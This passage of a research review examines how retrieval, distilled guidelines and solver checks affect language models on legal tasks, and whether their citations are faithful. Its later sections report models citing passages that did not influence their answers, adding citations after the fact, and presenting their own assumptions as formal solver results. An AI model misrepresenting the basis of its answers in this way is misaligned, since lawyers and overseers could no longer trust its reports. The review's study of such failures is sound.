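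The test included only questions for which ordinary keyword and embedding searches both failed to rank the right passage in the top ten. A language model read each statute in full and wrote a short note on how each passage fits into it. Searching the passages together with their notes put the right one in the top ten for 59% of the 300 Polish questions and 55% of the 158 Danish ones. When a smaller model wrote the notes, the figures fell to about 42% and 40%. Changing the embedding model made almost no difference.

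These notes can also omit exceptions. Under one Danish provision, the municipality allocates vacant homes for the elderly, except in a situation that another section covers. The note described the waiting list correctly but left out the exception, which the question was about.

A search can also find a passage that explains a rule but miss the rule itself. Jalocha and Michelsen checked 46 sound questions by hand. In 33 of them, the right passage ranked below at least one passage it referred to. With a small k, the model could then receive a definition without the rule that uses it. The study measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how much these failures would affect answers.

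A system that only follows references from the main rule can also miss an exception. In the invented Rental Code, the exception in section 11 cites the main rule in section 10, but section 10 doesn't cite section 11. A system that starts from section 10 therefore has to look up which provisions cite it. To then find the definition of "rent" in section 2, it has to recognize the word as a defined term, because section 11 doesn't refer to the definition. Jalocha and Michelsen acknowledge that their questions cover only references from the right passage to others, not references from other passages to the right one.

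Every link followed adds text, most of which may be unnecessary. If a search returns ten provisions and each cites three others, one step adds up to 30 provisions and a second adds up to 90 more, making 130 in total. Overlapping references would reduce that number, but looking up everything that cites a central rule could greatly increase it. Jalocha and Michelsen limited their questions to one step, partly because the extra passages from longer chains often introduced noise when a model was writing the questions.

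Chae and colleagues found that citations led directly to needed provisions more often than similarity of meaning did, but the hit rates were only 15.6% for citations and 4.1% for similarity. A system that followed every link in the Rental Code would find the exception and the definition of rent, but it would also retrieve every other section that cites section 10 and the definition of any other defined word in those sections.

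## Selected and structured law compared with full text

Following every cross-reference in a code soon produces more text than a developer would want in a prompt. Choosing fewer provisions is one way to cut it down, but developers can also rewrite the law or rearrange it. In the deposit dispute, the options would look like this:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Selecting | The official text of sections 2, 10 and 11 |
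| Distilling | "The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy, less any unpaid rent. Heating and water charges are not rent." |
| Structuring | Questions to answer in order (When did the tenancy end? Does the tenant owe anything? Is that debt rent?), with the matching section beside each |

Selecting sections of the law keeps their original wording, so the model still has to work out how they fit together. In a distilled version, someone has already worked this out. A structured version sets out what the model should examine, and may well be longer than the original sections. Many systems combine these methods, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

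### Freedom of assembly at the European Court of Human Rights

The most elaborate test of structure comes from Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, in *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models*. Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of assembly. Each model read the Court's short summary of the facts of a real case, decided whether the state had violated Article 11, and wrote the reasoning for its decision. The researchers compared six treatments:

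- No context: the model had only the facts.
- Doctrinal outline: the prompt set out the steps of an Article 11 analysis, with 16 questions to consider, but no case law.
- Retrieved passages: a keyword and embedding search supplied up to 20 extracts from the Court's guide to its Article 11 case law, up to a limit of 12,000 tokens.
- Graph of doctrine: the researchers turned the same guide into a network that links each legal test to questions, rulings and example facts. A model chose three to seven starting points, and the system collected what was linked to them, up to 20,000 tokens.
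- Side by side: the prompt had one section of retrieved passages and another from the graph.
- Fused outline: GPT-5 first combined both sources into an outline for the case, listing the questions that arose, the rulings that bore on them and the issues likely to be decisive. Its instructions were not to assess or predict the outcome.

The table shows averages over seven set-ups: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort. The reasoning score runs from 0 to 1. Most of it comes from language models that graded the reasoning against the Court's on points such as legal accuracy, depth and use of precedent.

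| Treatment | Correct outcomes, all set-ups | Correct outcomes, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning score, all set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 73% | 71% | 0.64 |
| Doctrinal outline | 75% | 77% | 0.64 |
| Retrieved passages | 80% | 100% | 0.68 |
| Graph of doctrine | 87% | 90% | 0.71 |
| Side by side | 90% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Fused outline | 96% | 92% | 0.78 |

The test used only 13 cases, all about one right, so a single case moves one model's result by almost 8 points. The paper lists 819 observations per treatment, but these come from the same 13 cases, each run in seven set-ups and scored nine times per set-up. The sample is too small and narrow to establish a ranking of the six treatments.

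Combining the passages with the graph added little to what the better source achieved alone. Across 91 decisions, set-ups got about three more right with both sources than with the graph alone. No set-up got more cases right with both than with its better single source. Six of the seven got the same number, and GPT-5 at high effort got one fewer. Providing both seems to have protected set-ups from receiving only the source that suited them less. For example, GPT-5 at low effort got 8 cases right with the passages, 11 with the graph and 11 with both. On reasoning, the average with both sources was the same as with the graph alone.

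The side-by-side version also scored lowest of the four retrieval treatments on how much of the context was relevant and how much the answers used. This is consistent with models using context less well when they are given more of it. But the system split its token budget equally between the two sources, so the model may have received less of each than in the single-source tests.

The fused outline has the best averages, but its advantage on outcomes is doubtful. The Court decided all 13 cases after the training cutoffs of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whereas most of the other models may have been trained on the judgments. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 got every case right with ordinary retrieved passages, but DeepSeek-R1 got two wrong with the fused outline. GPT-5, which wrote the outlines, may also have been trained on some of the judgments.

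The gain in reasoning is more consistent. The fused outline produced the highest reasoning score for every set-up, including GPT-4o (0.70, against 0.66 with passages) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.80, against 0.70 with the graph). Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because the judges gave credit for citing specific paragraphs of earlier rulings, and the outline lists those paragraphs with an instruction to cite them. The biggest improvements were in using precedent and showing sources. The outline also took three extra rounds of work by GPT-5, so GPT-4o had help from a stronger model as well as a better arrangement of the law. A free-form GPT-5 summary of the same material would have been a useful control.

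The paper also does not report how many of the 13 cases ended in a violation. If most did, a program that always answered "violation" would score well, and retrieved material might raise scores mainly by pushing models toward that answer. A similar bias toward one answer may have inflated the gains on the yes-or-no housing questions.

The paper's composite score, which adds a measure of context quality, exaggerates the benefit of retrieval because the published composites for treatments without retrieval are only three-quarters of their reasoning scores. Under the paper's formula, the two should be equal for those treatments. The same researchers also have a discussion paper on the question, *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (2026).

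### Guidelines for German employment contracts

In *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025), lawyers did the rewriting. The models had to classify 891 contract clauses as valid (697), unfair (82) or void (112).

Two lawyers grouped the void clauses by the reason they were void and wrote one "examination guideline" for each group, 24 in all. Under one guideline, a general ban on assigning or attaching an employee's claims is void if it appears in standard terms. This guideline is based on a section of the German Civil Code and a 1978 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice. It applies, for example, to a clause that excludes "the partial or complete assignment and/or pledging of the remuneration to third parties."

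The 24 guidelines average 27 words each, or about 650 words in total. They are based on 41 sources: 12 laws, averaging 160 words, and 29 court rulings, averaging about 3,700. The models received no law, all 24 guidelines, or full-text sources. In the full-text condition, each void clause came with the exact laws and rulings that made it void, as in an oracle condition. Every other clause came with two randomly chosen sources, on the same topic where possible.

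The table shows roughly how many of the 112 void clauses each model caught, followed by how many other clauses it wrongly called void. The counts come from the paper's rounded precision and recall figures.

| Model | No law | Guidelines | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 / 42 | 90 / 44 | 41 / 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36 / 84 | 73 / 57 | 55 / 20 |
| Grok-2 | 34 / 119 | 92 / 92 | 55 / 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28 / 57 | 80 / 62 | 60 / 49 |

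GPT-4o did clearly better with the guidelines, catching more than twice as many void clauses as it did with the full text. Its F1 score on void clauses (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.73 with the guidelines and 0.49 with the full text. Gemini's was 0.62 with the guidelines and 0.54 with the full text. For Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, the guidelines mostly changed the balance between missed clauses and false alarms, and F1 stayed about the same (0.62 with the guidelines and 0.61 with the full text for Grok-2, 0.60 and 0.59 for DeepSeek-V3).

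A law firm might still prefer the guidelines for Grok-2. They helped it catch 37 more void clauses but also led to 79 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a void clause is more than about twice as bad as having to check a valid one. Wardas and Matthes consider missed void clauses the biggest risk, because lawyers can be liable for them.

The paper's headline figure of 80%, which only GPT-4o reached, is an F1 score averaged over the three classes and weighted by their size. It is less impressive than it looks because most of the clauses are valid, so a program that called every clause valid would score 69%. When given no law, three of these four models scored 62% and GPT-4o scored 70%. When given the full text, the four scored between 67% and 75%.

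A more serious problem is that the lawyers wrote the guidelines from the void clauses in the dataset. The guidelines therefore cover exactly the reasons the test clauses are void, which makes them something like a general answer key. A fair test would use contracts the lawyers had not seen, with some clauses void for reasons no guideline covers. The full-text condition also had an advantage. The models were told to call a clause void only under the law they received, and a valid clause came with just two sources, so there was less law it could seem to break. With guidelines, the model compared every clause with all 24 rules, which probably accounts for some of the extra false alarms.

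The guidelines greatly reduced false alarms from one model, DeepSeek-R1. With no law provided, it correctly identified about 102 void clauses but wrongly labeled more than 430 others void. With guidelines, it correctly identified about 110 and wrongly labeled about 105. The researchers could not run it on the full text because it was slow and often failed to give its answer in the required format.

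Guidelines did not improve results on the merely unfair clauses, which none of them described. GPT-4o's F1 on that class was 0.26 with no law and 0.24 with guidelines. The task remains hard for newer models. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 did better on this dataset than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that more reasoning effort lowered scores because the models read ambiguous terms too critically. DeepSeek-R1's behavior fits that pattern.

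### Checking whether a statute applies

A developer can also let a model propose statutes freely and then test each one against the facts. LexGuard, which Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, presented in May 2026, does this for Chinese criminal law. It works in four steps:

1. In advance, a model translates the statutes into formal conditions, such as who acted, what they did, with what intent and with what harm. Each set of conditions leads to a penalty range.
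2. For each case, one model acting as prosecutor and another acting as defense lawyer extract the facts and propose statutes.
3. The system looks up the formal conditions of the proposed statutes and matches the facts to them.
4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, rejects the statutes whose conditions the facts don't meet. If several remain, priority rules decide, for example by preferring the more specific one.

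In the deposit dispute, section 40 would fail at the last step because the lease isn't commercial. The paper's own example involves a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine. The solver tries the penalty rules for drug trafficking from the most severe down. It rejects those for large and medium quantities, then the one for small quantities in serious circumstances, which leaves a sentence of up to three years.

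Chen and colleagues tested the system on groups of easily confused statutes, such as theft and fraud, or robbery and extortion. The figures below are percentages of the cases in which at least one statute in the group applied. All four versions use GPT-5.2.

| Version | Fully correct selection | Missed an applicable statute | Chose a wrong similar statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 58.57 | 39.39 | 6.39 |
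| Prompt with reasoning steps | 55.75 | 42.20 | 6.39 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 62.53 | 35.29 | 7.54 |
| LexGuard | 88.71 | 9.68 | 1.61 |

Little of the rise from 58.57% to 88.71% comes from rejecting similar statutes that don't apply. The plain model seldom chose one of those. Its main error was leaving out a statute that did apply, and LexGuard cut those omissions by about 30 points. That is odd for a check designed to reject statutes. The two advocates may have proposed statutes that a single model overlooked, or the formal conditions may have supplied legal knowledge it lacked. As the paper describes them, the three comparison prompts don't include the wording of the statutes, so part of the gain may come from having that text.

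On a collection of real judgments, the check worked more as expected. For statutes defining particular offenses, precision rose from 70.7% to 81.0% and recall fell from 81.1% to 77.1%. F1 rose by only 3.5 points, to 79.0%. A separate experiment on the same collection removed one component at a time. Without the solver, the arguing models' F1 fell to 61.0%, below the single plain model's 69.9% in this experiment (75.5% in the main comparison), so the solver evidently matters to this system. But the researchers didn't run this experiment on the confusing groups, so it can't explain the 30-point gain there.

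The breakdown by group is another reason for caution. It lists eleven groups in which LexGuard made errors, each with three or four cases. LexGuard got every case wrong in three of these groups, including the one on smuggling.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in extracting facts can carry through the whole process. In the methamphetamine case, the text given to the system mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no convictions. Both advocates still reported previous convictions, and the solver then confirmed that the article on repeat offenders applied, which calls for a heavier punishment. Chen and colleagues also note that the system covers only statutes and can't fully represent provisions that are deliberately vague. Each case takes about ten model calls and 107 seconds, and costs about 8 cents.

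### Less guidance with the same amount of law

*Less is Better*, Lee and Lee's study of Korean building law, reduced the instructions but kept the legal text the same, so despite its title it is not evidence for giving a model less law. In every version, Gemini 1.5 Pro received the whole Building Act and its subordinate regulations, about 546,000 tokens, and had to list the provisions relevant to a question.

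The shortest prompt asked for all related provisions. An "exhaustive" prompt told the model to follow references from one provision to the next until they stopped being relevant. A "structured" prompt told it to work through the levels of the legal hierarchy in a set order. Each prompt had two versions, one of which also supplied a list of provision titles. In a second step, the model answered the question using the text of the provisions it had listed. GPT-4o judged whether the answer reached the same conclusion as the official one.

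| Search instructions | Correct out of 171 | Correct out of 171, with titles |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 108 (63.16%) | 105 (61.40%) |
| Exhaustive | 104 (60.82%) | 106 (61.99%) |
| Structured | 99 (57.89%) | 107 (62.57%) |

Without the titles, the unguided prompt did best, beating the structured one by nine questions. With the titles, the structured prompt led by two. All these differences are small, and the model ran at settings that add randomness to its answers, so the results don't clearly show that detailed search instructions helped this model. Lee and Lee tested only this one, and another might respond differently.

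In the study, the model answered from a selected list of provisions. With the exhaustive prompt, the list averaged 10.7 provisions, or 7.6 when the model also had the titles. The model never answered directly from all 546,000 tokens, and no version used an ordinary search, so the results can't show whether full text would have done better or worse.

The results do hint at an advantage of reading the whole code before selecting provisions. With the exhaustive prompt, the model listed the Building Act's article of definitions for 101 of the 171 questions, although that article was not among the five provisions the questions mentioned most often. An ordinary search can easily miss definitions, as in the deposit dispute. But the study doesn't show how often the definitions changed an answer. With the titles, the model listed that article for only 59 questions and got two more answers right.

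### Structure, expertise or length

None of these four studies compares a few provisions with many while keeping the wording and everything else the same. In the German exam test by Zubaer and colleagues, ten provisions from the answer key preserved most of the benefit of about 47, which is better evidence for selecting provisions. The contract study involved no selection, since every prompt contained all 24 guidelines.

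Length may explain some of the contract result, because the guidelines together are less than a fifth as long as an average ruling. If length were the main problem, though, the guidelines should have helped every model, but DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 did about as well overall with the full text. Padding the guidelines with irrelevant rulings until they were as long as the full-text sources would test the effect of length directly.

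Structure alone seems to do very little. The outline of Article 11 doctrine left the average reasoning score unchanged, and telling GPT-5.2 to check the elements of each statute slightly lowered its score on the confusing groups. On the German exams, giving the names of the right provisions without their text didn't help either. Structure may help when the model also has the relevant law, but the systems that combined the two also did much more work per case, which could explain some of their gains.

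GPT-4o's large gain on contracts most likely comes from experts having already distilled the law into guidelines. Given a ruling, the model has to read it, work out the rule and apply that rule to a new clause. A guideline already contains the rule and its result, so the model only has to recognize the type of clause. Paying lawyers to write guidelines once could make good sense for a narrow task that a firm repeats thousands of times. Writing them would be much harder for a service that takes questions on the whole German Civil Code and its case law.

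Distilled law also has to be checked and updated. A guideline can omit an exception, just as a search can miss one, and the model then has no official text in which to find it. If the legislature shortened the deposit deadline to 14 days, an up-to-date search would return the new section 10, but the distilled version would still give the landlord 30 days until a lawyer rewrote it.

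## Whether citations show what the model relied on

A lawyer who gets an answer with three citations can look up all three. It is tempting to go further and read them as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but accurate citations don't necessarily provide one. Suppose a model tells the tenant in the deposit dispute that the landlord owed her $600 by 31 March. A citation in that answer could fail in three ways:

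| Question | A citation that fails |
|---|---|
| Does the cited provision exist? | Section 400, which is not in the Rental Code |
| Does it support the statement? | Section 40 for the 30-day deadline, although it allows 90 days |
| Did it influence the answer? | Section 10 for the 30-day deadline, when the model would have given 30 days without reading it |

Only the last question concerns faithfulness. The tenant's lawyer can answer the other two by checking the Rental Code, but can't tell from the answer whether the model used the section it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) defines a faithful citation as one that both supports the statement and causally influenced it. The paper calls it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from its parametric knowledge and then looks for a matching passage.

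### Error rates of commercial research tools

The best-known test of commercial legal tools checked whether cited sources existed and supported the answers, but not whether they influenced them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal queries to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had promoted retrieval as a remedy for hallucinations. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. In one case, Westlaw's tool attributed a statement to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

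The tools had other problems besides hallucinations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

These results are for tools as they were in May 2024, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which gives a rate of 43% for GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the comparison. A later LLRX article (2026) advises caution because the products have changed since.

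A newer test found better results for AI research tools, but it did not include the products tested earlier. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal products led in authoritativeness, a measure of how well sources support an answer. A press release from Alexi on Business Wire reports 80% accuracy for its product and 71% for the lawyers.

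All the market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors can withhold poor results, the published results will look better than the market as a whole. Afane and colleagues tested Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI in 2026, but only on unemployment insurance law.

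### Removing a provision

To measure influence, researchers have to change what the model reads. The simplest test removes one provision and checks how much the model's score for its original answer falls:

influence of provision i = score with the full context − score with i removed

The score is the probability that the model gives to that answer, or often the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the context contains sections 10, 11 and 40, and the model answers $600. With invented probabilities, the test might look like this:

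| Provision removed | Score for "$600" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| Section 10 (main rule) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Section 11 (exception for unpaid rent) | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Section 40 (commercial leases) | 0.92 | −0.02 |

Section 11 has by far the most influence, because without it the model would probably answer $1,000. Section 10 is just as necessary in law, but removing it makes little difference because the model learned from training that landlords have to return deposits. Removing section 40 slightly raises the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If section 40 had instead led the model to the wrong answer, $450, it might have had the most influence, so a high influence score doesn't mean that a provision governs the case.

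The test can also miss a provision that matters. Suppose the context also includes a housing regulation that repeats section 11 word for word, and the score is still 0.90. Removing only section 11 lowers the score to 0.89, because the model can still read the same rule in the regulation. Removing only the regulation has the same effect, but removing both lowers the score to 0.25. Someone who tested the provisions one at a time would conclude that the model had ignored an exception its answer depended on.

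Removing provisions in combination can solve this. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a provision adds over every order in which the provisions could enter the context. If sections 10 and 40 are always present, section 11 adds 0.64 when it enters before the regulation (0.89 − 0.25) and 0.01 when it enters after (0.90 − 0.89), for an average of 0.325. The regulation gets the same value, so the two sum to the full 0.65.

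The number of combinations to test doubles with each added provision, from 8 for three provisions to 1,024 for ten and over a quadrillion for fifty, so researchers usually test a sample. The model may also have learned a rule in training, in which case it can still use the rule after researchers remove it from the prompt.

### Search rank and measured influence

A passage that closely resembles the question may have little influence on the model's answer. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, found almost no correlation between resemblance and influence on 1,116 questions about European human rights law. Experts had answered each question and cited specific paragraphs from the Court's judgments.

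The study, presented in June 2026, tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which answered each question from ten retrieved passages. The researchers removed one or two passages at a time and estimated each passage's influence from how the answer's score changed. They then trained a small re-ranker to predict influence from the text of the question and passage. For questions outside its training set, the re-ranker chose ten passages from the top fifty search results, and the model answered from those.

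| Model and choice of passages | Cited text supports the sentence | Citations match the experts' in content |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, similarity search | 74.76% | 54.65% |
| Mistral, general-purpose re-ranker | 76.44% | 57.35% |
| Mistral, influence-trained re-ranker | 79.78% | 61.32% |
| Llama, similarity search | 72.80% | 50.25% |
| Llama, general-purpose re-ranker | 74.34% | 52.24% |
| Llama, influence-trained re-ranker | 75.50% | 55.97% |

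Citation quality improved for both models, but the general-purpose re-ranker, which was not trained on influence, achieved only part of the gain. The experts' paragraphs moved up from an average of 37th place among the fifty candidates to 11th or 12th. Random order would have put them at about 25th, so the similarity ranking was worse than random. The content of the answers hardly changed, improving by less than half a point on all three measures.

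The first measure in the table tests whether the cited passages support the answer, although the paper calls it "citation faithfulness". Elganayni and Saleh used influence to choose the passages but did not check whether the models cited the passages that had influenced them. The study is therefore good evidence that influence scores can improve a search, but it doesn't establish that the resulting citations show what the models relied on.

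The two models' influence scores had a correlation of 0.480, while the re-rankers trained on those scores had a correlation of 0.858. Elganayni and Saleh conclude that training removed noise specific to each model and left a shared signal. This is plausible, but both re-rankers started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same questions, which may account for some of the agreement. When a model used the other model's re-ranker, it kept only 43% to 51% of the citation gains, so what influences one model evidently only partly predicts what influences another.

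One example also shows why influence is a risky substitute for legal relevance. The question was about the criteria for disclosing electronic data to the defense in a criminal case. Similarity search filled eight of the ten places with passages on press freedom, apparently because they shared words like "criteria" and "disclosure", and Mistral presented press-freedom factors as the test for disclosure. After re-ranking, the right paragraph came first and the answer opened with the right doctrine, but it still cited a passage about complaints over search-engine results. Elganayni and Saleh acknowledge that training on a model's behavior may reinforce its biases.

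*RAG-E* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, January 2026) seems to show a starker mismatch between the documents a search ranks highest and those that shape the answer. The researchers used approximate Shapley values to rank ten retrieved documents by influence. They report that models "ignored" the search's top-ranked document for 47.4% to 66.7% of queries, meaning that it was not among the three most influential. Elganayni and Saleh describe this as complete disregard, which is too strong, because the fourth most influential document may still have shaped the answer.

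If influence had nothing to do with search rank, the top-ranked document would fall outside the three most influential 70% of the time. Even the worst result, 66.7%, is slightly lower than that, so the top-ranked document had more influence than chance would predict, though often not much more.

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on conversational questions and food-safety documents, not on legal questions. Some of the documents were near-duplicates. Removing these lowered the rate from 53.4% to 48.9% for Llama and from 66.7% to 64.7% for Gemma, as we might expect if copies divide the influence between them. A model may also be right to skip the top result, since the similarity ranking in the human rights study was a poor guide to what the experts cited.

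### Citations added after the answer

The re-ranking study also repeats a widely cited claim that models add as many as 57% of their citations after the fact. The figure comes from the December 2024 paper by Wallat and colleagues, who tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, on general questions answerable from Wikipedia.

The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited to one document, added it to the end of another, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 12% when it was chosen at random. The 57% comes from planted phrases in the condition with the highest rate, so it doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that a model adds after the fact.

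*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a reproduction with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, found much lower rates. Khan and Bhuyan planted four-word phrases in relevant but uncited passages. The citation moved to the altered passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

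Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model that cites the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words do appear there. The experiment also doesn't show where the answer came from, because the model could have learned about Ledger from the article and then chosen the citation by matching words. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B and found that its citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Relying on such cues is a poor way to cite law, because the wrong provision can share most of its words with the right one.

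Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether the answer itself came from memory by replacing a date or number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one. In the deposit case, this would mean changing "30 days" to "33 days" in section 10. If the model then answers 33, it has used the text, but if it still answers 30, it has used its memory.

Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory. The four larger models still attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. The share of claims from memory depends on how implausible the false value in the passage is. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Some of the measured reliance on memory was therefore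 a reasonable response to an implausible date.

Removing passages was a poor way to identify claims the model made from memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, the one-at-a-time removal test correctly distinguished them only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Automated checks of whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance.

The support checks failed because the checker overlooked wrong numbers. Abbas and colleagues had edited the true value out of every passage, and none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory had a cited passage containing the stated value. The checker still rated those claims as better supported than the claims taken from the text. In law, a checker with this flaw could approve a 30-day deadline with a citation to a section that allows 90 days. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that a model answering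 from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is probably true in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because no passage contained the true value.

In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the edited text for 191 of them. Most models in the altered EU law experiment also followed false texts, so retrieved law can influence answers.

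This doesn't show what happens when the text and the model's memory agree, as they usually do. A model might follow section 10 if it contradicted the model's memory, yet not need it when both give 30 days. The text and memory may often agree on the Polish exam questions, since the model got most of them right without being given any law. Either source may have been enough by itself, in which case there may be no clear answer as to which one the model relied on.

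### Short contexts and short lists of citations

A model's written reasoning can also be misleading evidence of how it reached its answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models on whether clauses in non-disclosure agreements logically imply a given statement. The models translated the text into formal logic and reported what a solver would conclude from it. The researchers then ran a real solver on the same logic.

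One clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This does not strictly imply that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose. The models often filled such gaps with unstated assumptions. They presented conclusions that the solver had not reached as results of the formal logic in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's figure to 28.6%.

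The models' own conclusions were more accurate than the solver's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0%, while the solver, working from Claude's translations, scored 74.5%. The translations often contained errors that the models could work around by reasoning informally. An explanation can therefore misrepresent how a model reached its answer even when the answer is right. The study concerns reasoning rather than citations, but a citation may likewise be unfaithful even when the model explains how it applied the provision.

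A short context still has practical advantages. If provisions average 160 words, as the laws in the German contract study did, a lawyer can read three in a couple of minutes, whereas fifty would run to 8,000 words. With a short context, she can check every statement in the answer against everything the model received, and she may notice a near-miss provision or a missing definition. It is also feasible to test how every combination of three provisions influences the answer, but not every combination of fifty.

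A model that cites only three provisions may have received fifty, and one it didn't cite may have changed its answer. Even when the context is short, citations are weak evidence of what the model used. If a model is asked about a deadline, receives only section 10 and has to cite something, it will cite section 10, whether it read the deadline there or remembered it from training.

A lawyer who checks the amount and deadline against the Rental Code can rely on her own reading, so it makes little difference to her whether the cited section influenced the model's answer. It matters more to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, or whether its answers will stay correct when the law changes. If the deposit deadline were shortened, a model answering from memory could still give landlords 30 days and cite the new section 10 for it. Developers can test for this in advance by changing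 the deadline in a test copy of the Code and asking the question again.
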